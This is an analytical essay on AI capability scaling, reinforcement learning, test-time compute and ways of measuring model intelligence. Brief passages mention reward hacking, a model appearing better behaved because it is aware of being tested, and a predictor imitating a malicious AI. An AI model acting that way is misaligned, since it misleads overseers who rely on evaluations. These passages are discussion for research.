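The model capped at 1,500 did not exceed that rating. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1,000-rated player is somewhat like a 1,500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of a 1,500-rated player compared with a 2,000-rated one. In common positions, players in the stronger group also chose more similar moves, which leaves less for a vote to correct. This is discouraging for open problems because the benefit disappeared at a level of play still far below the best in the world. Zhang and colleagues also say that cancelling errors is no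 evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

### Learning from answers instead of authors

Reinforcement learning trains a model to get answers right rather than to imitate human text. If a program can check the answer, the model gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whether or not a person ever wrote anything like it. A Go program that learned from scratch by playing against itself became far stronger than any human. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls training on checkable answers the dominant way to train reasoning models after pre-training.

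In the most common method, the model makes a group of attempts at a problem and compares them with one another. Attempt i gets an "advantage" of

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group, and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

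So the method gets little training signal on the hardest problems. A model with a 0.1 percent chance of solving a problem will succeed at least once in eight attempts less than 1 percent of the time. Go doesn't have this difficulty, because when a program plays against itself one side nearly always wins.

### New abilities, or old ones made reliable?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, started a dispute about whether this training adds any abilities. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning, and counted a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts was right. Researchers call the share of problems solved this way pass@k, or coverage. One test followed Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 821 competition-style mathematics problems that it had not trained on:

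| Training steps | Solved on the first attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reinforcement learning nearly tripled the model's success on a first attempt, but given 256 attempts, the base model, which hadn't had this training, solved more problems. The same pattern appeared in code, in visual problems, and in models of up to 32 billion parameters. The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in a 2024 competition within 1,024 attempts. The trained model solved 19, all of which were among those 23. But in a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved one that the base model had missed.

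With so many attempts, a model could get a mathematics answer right by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to problems it rarely got right. For 24 of the 25 school-level problems they checked, at least one solution reached the answer through correct reasoning. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the coding results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

They concluded that after reinforcement learning, a model needs fewer attempts to find solutions it could already produce, but gains no new ability and can lose some rarer solutions. Distillation, which is training on a stronger model's worked solutions, did raise the share of problems solved, however many attempts the model was given. But the strongest model has no stronger model to learn from. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), a report on a family of open models, found that distillation worked very well for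 smaller models, while surpassing the teacher took large-scale reinforcement learning on problems of increasing difficulty.

Better reliability alone may also be a bigger gain than it sounds. The earlier model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time almost never finishes a task of 1,000 steps. Even with 256 attempts, its chance of finishing at least once is about 1 percent. If training raises its reliability to 99.9 percent per step, it finishes 37 percent of the time on the first attempt. A test like Yue's would count that as a new ability, although the model could already do every step. This effect is probably smallest on competition problems, which are short enough for a base model to solve with a bit of luck.

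Later results were mixed. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, also found that trained models lost more solvable problems than they gained. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report that another 2025 paper, *ProRL*, found that reinforcement learning can make new problems solvable if it runs for longer and under careful control. *The Invisible Leash* and *ProRL* share four authors, so their results are probably less opposed than they look. Ordinary training runs might narrow the range of problems a model can solve, while longer ones widen it.

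Cai and colleagues studied problems that a model fails on every attempt. They gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem to find those at the edge of its ability. A stronger model then supplied worked solutions to about twenty of those problems, and ordinary reinforcement learning followed. They repeated this three times, with five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Plain reinforcement learning lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts by 0.5 percentage points on average, while the new method raised it by 9.8 points. Counting each model separately, the base models had failed on 538 test problems, and 226 of these became solvable. Total failures fell only to 350, so the models must also have started failing on 38 problems that they could solve before.

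Some of the gain may not be new reasoning. One of the five starting models had already learned reasoning from DeepSeek's R1, yet it solved none of the 2024 competition problems on its first attempt and only 17 percent within 256 attempts. That is oddly low, so the extra training may partly have taught it to finish its answers or present them properly. The average for plain reinforcement learning also combines very different results. On the 2025 competition, this training raised one model's coverage from 12 to 37 percent and lowered another's from 20 to 10 percent.

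*Select and Improve* (2026) tested what a model must already be able to do before reinforcement learning can teach it to solve harder problems. The problems were chains of small algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Models that had seen some two-part chains before reinforcement learning learned to solve chains of three to five parts, but those that had seen only single problems didn't improve at all, even though they had every skill the chains required. *Select and Improve* acknowledges that this conflicts with an earlier paper, which found that reinforcement learning can teach models to combine skills they already have.

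These results don't all agree, but I think most of them fit the idea that reinforcement learning needs some initial ability to build on.

A model that solves a problem once in a few hundred attempts can learn to solve it reliably, and it may then occasionally solve a slightly harder one. An open problem has no known solution to learn from, so the model has to work up to it through easier problems whose answers a program can check, and mathematics has an almost endless supply of these.

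All these experiments used small models and far less computing than the leading companies use. Since then, AI systems have proved theorems that nobody had been able to prove, so a system that starts from human text can clearly go beyond the people who wrote it. It is much less clear which stage of training makes this possible. To find out, somebody would have to give a leading model an enormous number of attempts at an open problem before its reinforcement learning, and nobody seems to have published such a test.

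### How far prompting was supposed to go

In 2023, Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that carefully chosen prompts were the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of language models. They didn't expect this to be safe for work far beyond human level, partly because the model might predict what a malicious AI would write.

That range has held up reasonably well as an estimate of how far prompting can take a pure predictor. No model that had only been pre-trained seems to have solved a famous open problem. Companies went further mainly by rewarding correct answers, which is not the method Hubinger and colleagues recommended. Their claim was about safety, so the success of another method doesn't refute it. But they trusted predictive models largely because prediction is a simple objective, which should make it easier to be confident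 that a model has learned it and not some other goal. That argument doesn't carry over to models that have also had a lot of reinforcement learning.

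## How can "extra intelligence" be measured?

The success curve in the argument about hard problems requires a number for a model's capability, which nobody can measure directly. Researchers mostly use four other quantities instead: how well a model predicts text, how much computing went into training it, how it scores across many tests, and how long a task it can finish.

### Perplexity

If a language model is a simulator, the natural thing to measure is how well it predicts. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". You give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". You do the same for every token in a text the model hasn't trained on, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

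$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Here N is the number of tokens and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. L is called the log-perplexity or the pre-training loss, and perplexity is $e^L$. Lower values of either mean better predictions.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own code. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's best public model, is at 0.761 and an unreleased model is at 0.732, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese AI news site 机器之心. At these losses, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37 percent, and the unreleased model 48 percent.

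That small improvement per token compounds over a text because probabilities multiply, as they do along a chain of steps. Over 100 tokens, a model at 0.76 assigns the right continuation about $e^{15}$, or 3.3 million, times as much probability as a model at 0.91 does.

Pachocki's case for the measure is that new abilities keep appearing as the loss falls. GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year before they started solving important ones, at a loss of about 0.76. But Pachocki says it was not at all clear in advance that these abilities would appear at those points. In a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further and says nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would arrive at which loss. Mowshowitz adds that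 almost everything about AI has been improving at once, so the correlation doesn't prove that lower loss caused the results in mathematics.

It is also hard to judge how much of an improvement a given fall in loss is, because nobody knows how low the loss can go. It can't reach zero, since some of any text is unpredictable. Suppose a model's loss falls from 0.76 to 0.68. That removes half of the avoidable error if the minimum is 0.60, but only about a sixth if the minimum is 0.30.

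Comparing models from different companies is harder still, because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Microsoft avoided this problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text with OpenAI's tokens, and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested that companies report loss per byte of text instead. They would still need to agree on which text to use. A model's loss on OpenAI's code may be a poor guide to how well it predicts the outcome of a biology experiment.

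### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

Pachocki wanted AI companies to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea and called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ".

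Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own losses and praised OpenAI for sharing its figures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, most importantly that it leaves out reinforcement learning. The table lists some of the losses that 机器之心 took from Kaplan's charts alongside scores on Anthropic's capability index, which combines results from many tests. Losses can be compared only between models from the same company.

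| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

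A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The table also shows that the index rose by 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, although the underlying predictor hardly changed. This counts against the view that a better simulator matters most. Between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell a great deal and the index rose by another 27 points, but reinforcement learning also advanced, so the figures don't show how much of the second gain came from better prediction.

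OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Capability indices didn't speed up nearly as much. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens, as described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If earlier models improved mainly by making better use of long reasoning, their test scores could have risen quickly while their loss barely fell.

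Kaplan also objects to using loss as a limit. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a company near the limit could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the finished model, for instance by changing how it winds down training. A cap on pre-training might also push companies to use smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated tests, misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four recent models, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which could make it look better behaved than it is. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model.

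### Effective compute

Computing power has become a poor guide to capability, though it seems like a simpler unit because anyone can count the arithmetic operations in a training run. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations each, including some that were the most capable models available when they came out. Kaplan says better algorithms have driven most of the recent progress.

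Effective compute tries to include those algorithms. If C is the number of operations and A is how many times more efficient the methods are than those of some reference year, then

$$E = A \times C$$

If a new method reaches the same performance with half the operations, A doubles. Unlike loss, effective compute has a natural zero, so it makes sense to say that one model had ten times as much as another.

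A is hard to know. If methods get three times as efficient every year, a run of $10^{26}$ operations in late 2026 is equivalent to one of $2.7 \times 10^{27}$ operations with the methods of late 2023. If they get ten times as efficient each year, the same run is equivalent to $10^{29}$ operations. The two results differ by a factor of 37 after only three years, and the companies don't publish enough about their methods to settle which yearly rate is right.

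A also depends on what counts as the same performance. The training that turned GPT-4o into o1 did not lower the loss, so it added no effective compute by that measure, though it added a lot when measured by test scores. For some tasks, better methods may not be equivalent to any amount of extra compute, if the old methods would have failed with any amount.

The measure also leaves out most of the work of developing a model. A company may run thousands of experiments to find a better method and then need only a modest final training run. Kaplan considers computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, partly because of such experiments.

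### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A test score measures what a model can do more directly, but different tests have different scales. The research group Epoch AI puts them on one scale with a method from Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It gives every model a capability $C_m$ and every benchmark, or standard test, a difficulty $D_b$, and looks for the numbers that best fit all the known scores. The fit uses the logistic curve with one extra number, $a_b$, for how sharply scores on a benchmark rise with capability:

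$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

Suppose model A scores 90 percent on an easy test and 20 percent on a hard one. If $a_b$ is 1 for both tests, the hard test must be about 3.6 units more difficult. Model B has taken only the hard test and scores 50 percent. That puts B about 1.4 units above A, so B should score about 97 percent on the easy test. With enough overlap in the tests that models have taken, the method can place a 2023 model and a 2026 model on one scale even if they have no test in common.

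The index is the closest of the four measures to the c in the success curve. Its zero and step size are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius scale, so a model at 180 isn't 20 percent more capable than one at 150. Anthropic keeps its own version. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of online notes, that version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not comparable with Epoch's public ones. On Anthropic's scale, the best public model in late 2026 is Fable 5.2, at 179.4, and the company's November internal model is at 186.3. That gap of 6.9 points is larger than the 4.7 points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

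METR used the index to ask whether AI is speeding up its own development. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

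An index reflects only the tests that go into it. Most of these tests have answers that a program can mark, and their designers often choose questions because current models fail them. If a new training method helps with that kind of question, the index will rise faster than models' usefulness in a laboratory.

### METR's time horizon

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon has even odds on a task that takes an expert an hour, however long the model itself takes. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the shortest of the original tasks were 66 small pieces of software work that take people 1 to 30 seconds, and the longest were research problems on which most experts could make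 progress in eight hours.

By early 2026 models were reaching the end of this scale. Understanding AI gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12 hours, with a plausible range from 5 to 66 because few of the tasks were that long. METR then put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which was about as much as it could measure without new tasks, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced an updated suite for METR in November. The new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse when the work called for judgement, and METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

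Real work seems to be harder for models than the tests suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often its agents finished research tasks without help:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By these figures, the agents had a horizon of only two or three hours in October. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 to 41 times as long as those in real work at OpenAI and Google. One reason it gives is that benchmarks need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and such tasks are tidier than most work.

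The same table allows a rough check of the success curve. If the curve is right, the odds of success should have risen by the same factor in both rows. Between March and October, they rose by a factor of 2.9 on the shorter tasks and 3.6 on the longer ones. Those factors are fairly close, though the mix of tasks may also have changed.

A task's length also isn't the same as its difficulty. Copying out a phone book takes weeks but is easy, while a short proof may rest on an idea that almost nobody would have.

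### FrontierMath and the top of the scale

The benchmark FrontierMath shows how quickly a hard test can stop being useful. Epoch AI had mathematicians write several hundred original problems, and kept nearly all of them private so that models couldn't learn the answers in training. The problems range from advanced undergraduate to research level, and the hardest can take a specialist days. Each has a definite, hard-to-guess answer, such as a large number, that a program can check.

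When Epoch released the benchmark in November 2024, the best models solved under 2 percent of the problems. A month later OpenAI reported about 25 percent for an early version of o3, but Epoch measured only about 10 percent for the public version. In December 2025 OpenAI reported 40 percent for GPT-5.2 on the three easier tiers and 15 percent on the hardest. By September 2026 models had reached 94 percent.

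Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, gives the last figure in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), which scores 18 months of AI forecasts. Todd was more optimistic about AI progress than most people but still forecast only 32 percent for the end of 2026. Other AI experts also underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) did worse than the experts.

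Todd's forecast was 62 percentage points too low, but that makes it look worse than it was, because in the middle of the success curve a moderate error about the pace of progress produces a large error in the score. If we treat all the problems as equally hard, going from 2 to 32 percent on that curve takes a gain of 3.1 units, and going from 2 to 94 percent takes 6.6. Todd forecast the smaller gain in 25 months, and models made the larger one in 22, so capability rose a bit more than twice as fast as the forecast implied.

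Near the top of a test's range, by contrast, large differences in capability hardly change the score. On a test of 100 equally hard questions, a model that gets 94 right comes out 2.75 units above the test's difficulty, and one that gets 99 right comes out 4.6 units above it. If a model gets all 100, the best estimate of its capability is infinite. In practice, the test then gives only a lower limit on the model's capability, just as METR could only say "at least" 16 hours.

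Mistakes in the test make this worse. On MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. Understanding AI explains that about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 percent. Companies have stopped reporting MMLU results.

The usual remedy is to add harder questions, which lets an index such as Epoch's continue as older tests drop out. But test writers normally need to know the right answer to mark a response, so they can extend the scale only as far as problems that somebody has already solved.

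### Problems nobody has solved

An open problem falls outside the range of all these measures. METR can't measure how long a person takes to solve a problem that no one has solved, and Epoch can't estimate the difficulty of a question that every model has failed, except to say that it is hard. Perplexity can only be measured on text that someone has already written. Effective compute measures what went into a model, and estimating a chance of success from it requires results on similar problems.

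Once AI solves an open problem, researchers can estimate how much intelligence it required. The problem was within reach of the model that solved it, and probably harder for the models that had tried and failed. This is how Pachocki could connect the results in mathematics with a loss of about 0.76. But the loss describes only the pre-trained part of a system that also had reinforcement learning and test-time compute, so another company's model could solve the same problems at a quite different loss.

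Pachocki expects more transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Nobody can yet say whether any of them will help cure cancer.

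## Can more attempts or longer thinking replace a more capable model?

A company that wants to solve an open problem can wait for a more capable model or use more test-time compute with the one it has. If extra compute could always make up for a lack of capability, the company could solve even the hardest problems with its current model by buying more compute.

### How many attempts it takes

Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

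$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a model has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 63 percent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. If the chance per attempt is one in a million, the model needs about a million attempts to reach the same 63 percent, and about three million to reach 95 percent.

If a better model has ten times the chance p of succeeding on each attempt, it needs only about a tenth as many attempts. A million attempts at 100 dollars each cost 100 million dollars, so the better model would save about 90 million if its attempts cost no more. When p is very small, raising it tenfold takes a gain of 2.3 units on the success curve. Models gained about 6.6 units on FrontierMath in 22 months, or 2.3 units every eight months. Some of that gain probably came from longer reasoning, so the rate is only a rough guide. But it suggests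 that on a problem this hard, waiting a year for a better model could save more than any likely discount on computing.

The formula assumes that p is above zero, which is hard to check. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) describes a hypothetical problem with ten steps, each of which a model gets right half the time. The model needs about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it. Someone who stopped after 100 attempts would have a 91 percent chance of seeing only failures, and might conclude that the model couldn't solve the problem.

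### The early experiments

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much extra search can make up for less training in Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks and varied how many positions the program searched before each move. On a nine-by-nine board, a network trained with a tenth of the compute needed about fifteen times as much search to play equally well. At that rate, a network trained with a hundredth of the compute would need about 225 times as much search.

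Jones was surprised that search could replace training so easily, possibly because search only has to find a good move in one position, whereas training has to prepare the network for all of them. But Hex is a favourable case, because a program that knows the rules can play out possible moves without error. Even in Hex, each network's strength levelled off as the search grew.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) asked language models the same question up to 10,000 times. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9 percent on its first attempt and 56 percent within 250 attempts. The best system at the time fixed 43 percent in one attempt. Repeated attempts could also be cheaper. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6 percent for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per bug with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed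 26.7 percent for $51.

Brown and colleagues plotted coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, against the number of attempts on a logarithmic scale. Models from the same family had curves of about the same shape, with the weaker models' curves shifted sideways. A sideways shift on a logarithmic scale means multiplying by a constant, so a weaker model could match a stronger one by making some fixed multiple of the stronger model's attempts.

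Gemma-2B, a small Google model, raised its coverage of a set of competitive programming problems from 0.02 to 7.1 percent with 10,000 attempts. The eight Pythia models were the one exception. They solved none of these problems in 10,000 attempts each, perhaps because their training included less code. If their chance of success per attempt was one in a billion, more attempts would eventually have worked, but would have been too expensive to run.

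A month later, in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked whether a fixed amount of computing is better spent on a bigger model or on giving a smaller one more computation when it answers. They used a version of Google's PaLM 2 and 500 high-school competition problems, which they sorted into five groups by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts. The model could revise its answers or search among partial solutions with the help of a second model that scored each step. They compared it with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and answered once.

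To make the comparison fair, Snell and colleagues gave the smaller model all the computing that the larger one would have used, including in training. If the larger model has M times as many parameters, the smaller one can use

$$M + 3\,\frac{D_{\text{pretrain}}}{D_{\text{inference}}}\,(M-1)$$

times its normal test-time compute, where the two D's are the numbers of tokens it reads in pre-training and writes in use. With M at 14, a model that writes 0.16 tokens for each one it trained on gets about 258 times its normal compute per question. One that writes 22 gets only about 16 times as much, because the larger model's training cost is spread over many more answers.

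On easy and medium questions, the smaller model with extra compute generally did better, provided it didn't have too many questions to answer. On the hardest questions, no method made much progress, and the computing was better spent on the larger model. Snell and colleagues concluded that computing used to train a model and computing used to answer questions aren't interchangeable one for one.

The coverage formula explains much of this. The searches used at most 256 answers per question. If a model gets a question right once in 10,000 attempts, 256 attempts give it a 2.5 percent chance of at least one correct answer. The model may have been unable to solve the hardest questions at all, or it may just have needed more than 256 attempts.

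### Why benchmarks improve more slowly than single problems

According to the formula, the chance of failing on a particular problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Yet when Brown and colleagues averaged over a whole benchmark, progress was much slower, and roughly followed a power law:

$$-\ln(\text{coverage}) \approx a\,k^{-b}$$

When coverage is high, the left side nearly equals the share of problems still unsolved. If b is 0.3, making ten times as many attempts halves that share. On a single problem where p is 1 percent, going from 100 attempts to 1,000 cuts the chance of failure from 37 percent to 0.004 percent.

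*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows how the unsolved share of a benchmark can follow a power law even though the chance of failing each problem falls exponentially with more attempts. After k attempts, a model has probably solved most problems whose chance of success per attempt, p, is well above 1/k, and few of those with p well below it. The unsolved share therefore depends on how many problems have a very small p. If the share of problems with p below some small value x is proportional to $x^b$, the unsolved share falls as a power law with exponent b. The paper also proves the converse, that a power law requires this kind of tail. In data from Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems, failure rates on individual problems did fall exponentially, and the distribution of success rates had roughly the tail needed to produce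 the power law.

A benchmark's slow curve is therefore misleading for someone who wants to solve one particular problem. The next few attempts may solve it, or its p may be so low that the next thousand will fail. Only p for that problem matters, and a run of failures gives just an upper limit on it.

### Does the result on hard questions still hold?

PaLM 2 is now very old, and some of the questions it couldn't answer are routine for current models. What could still hold is the pattern, in which extra attempts help least on whatever is hardest for the model in question. Epoch AI tested this by running GPT-5 on 290 FrontierMath problems 32 times:

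| Runs | Solved at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 4 | 39% |
| 8 | 43% |
| 16 | 45% |
| 32 | 46% |

Each doubling added less than the one before. Epoch then picked ten of the unsolved problems and tried each 100 more times, but solved none. It guessed that GPT-5 would never get past 50 percent, and that all the models available in October 2025 would together stay below 70 percent, no matter how often they were run.

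Newer models scored well above both figures, but errors in the test had caused part of the apparent ceiling. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports that Epoch later corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed 12, after which all scores rose. When the official answer is wrong, a model can't get credit for a correct one, however many attempts it makes. On the corrected version, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 both scored about 87 percent on the three easier tiers.

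The following results on the hardest tier predate the correction. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that all runs of all earlier models had together solved 13 of the tier's 48 problems. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 in one run, including four that no model had solved before. Part of its advantage may have come from the extra computing that Pro models use on each question. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, ten runs of the ordinary GPT-5.4 together solved 38 percent of the tier, the same share as GPT-5.4 Pro. So repeated attempts can match a stronger version from the same generation of models, provided something can pick out the right answers.

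*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) seems to contradict Snell and colleagues, because hard questions gained the most in its tests. Using 15 to 20 times as much computing raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points on easy questions, 8.5 on medium ones and 9.0 on hard ones. However, a question counted as hard if the model got it right less than a quarter of the time, and average accuracy on those questions was 8.4 percent. The hardest questions in Snell's study were much harder for the model tested there. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a pattern that fits both results, in which extra attempts mostly repeat failures when a model is too weak, help a lot when some correct solutions are within reach, and add little once the model nearly always succeeds.

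More direct evidence on capability comes from *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), which tested five sizes of one model family, up to 70 billion parameters, on more than 4,000 problems each. Success fell exponentially as problems got harder, roughly as

$$p \approx e^{-h/h_0}$$

where h is the hardness of the problem and $h_0$ is a scale that grew with the size of the model. If a larger model has twice the $h_0$, its success rate is the square root of the smaller model's. A rate of 25 percent becomes 50 percent, which saves half the attempts. A rate of one in a million becomes one in a thousand, which saves 99.9 percent of them. On this law, a better model is worth far more on hard problems than the logistic curve implies, since on that curve one gain multiplies the odds by the same factor everywhere. The models in the study are small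 by current standards, though, and nobody knows whether the law extends to problems that need a new idea.

So Snell's result still seems to hold in relative terms. Repetition can't be expected to solve a problem when p is far below one divided by the number of attempts anyone can afford. Doubling the budget only halves that threshold.

### One long attempt

Independent attempts don't build on what earlier ones found. A model that continues one attempt can notice that an approach has failed and try another. However, longer thinking isn't enough by itself. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found that models write more on harder problems, but warns that long reasoning can carry an early mistake forward.

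In mathematics, the proof checker Lean can catch such mistakes. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) built a simple loop in which a model edits a proof, gets Lean's error messages after every edit, and from time to time replaces the record of its work with a summary of what it has learned. Successful attempts went through as many as 1,123 of these summaries or took as long as 95 hours. On five problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, a single extended attempt with Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 82.5 percent of the time at an average cost of 138 dollars. Starting afresh up to three times cost 202 dollars for at least the same success rate. With a larger budget, repeated attempts did better than a single extended one.

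More reasoning between edits also increased the number of problems solved and reduced the cost of each. On 100 undergraduate competition problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 89 at $20.63 each with low reasoning effort, and 99 at $5.34 each with high effort.

Using a more capable model helped more than giving a weaker one a larger budget. On a test of 100 research conjectures with known solutions, the loop solved 66 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and a budget of $25 per problem. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it solved as many for less than $9 per problem. On 100 hard algebra problems, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 at $38 per problem, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 81 at $113. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave several models the same budget on open problems, and only the newest model solved any.

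Many agents working in parallel may be closer to one long attempt than to many separate ones. Moalla and colleagues note that the roughly 10,000 agents in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations exchanged millions of messages. If one agent proves a lemma and the others use it, each agent's chance of success rises and the coverage formula no longer applies.

### Learning during the attempt

A model can also keep training while it works on a problem. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) applied reinforcement learning to one problem at a time. The open model gpt-oss-120b made 512 attempts, trained on the results, and repeated this 50 times, at a cost of about $500 per problem. New attempts could start from good earlier solutions.

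Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average reward, but here only the best solution matters. The method therefore gives an attempt with reward R a weight proportional to $e^{\beta R}$. If β is 50, an attempt that scores 1.1 counts about 148 times as much as one that scores 1.0. The table compares the results with the best of 25,600 separate attempts by the same model without further training:

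| Task | Best human | Best of 25,600 | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound in a problem of Erdős's (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| Running time of a graphics-chip program, in microseconds (lower is better) | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Lower bound in an inequality (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |

On the second task, 25,600 separate attempts produced nothing close to the best human program, while the same number of attempts with training beat it. On the third, AlphaEvolve had already reached a better bound, 0.9610. The comparison with separate attempts doesn't isolate the effect of training, because those attempts also couldn't build on one another. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also ran a system that reused earlier solutions without training. It did worse than their own, but its long prompts cut many of its attempts short.

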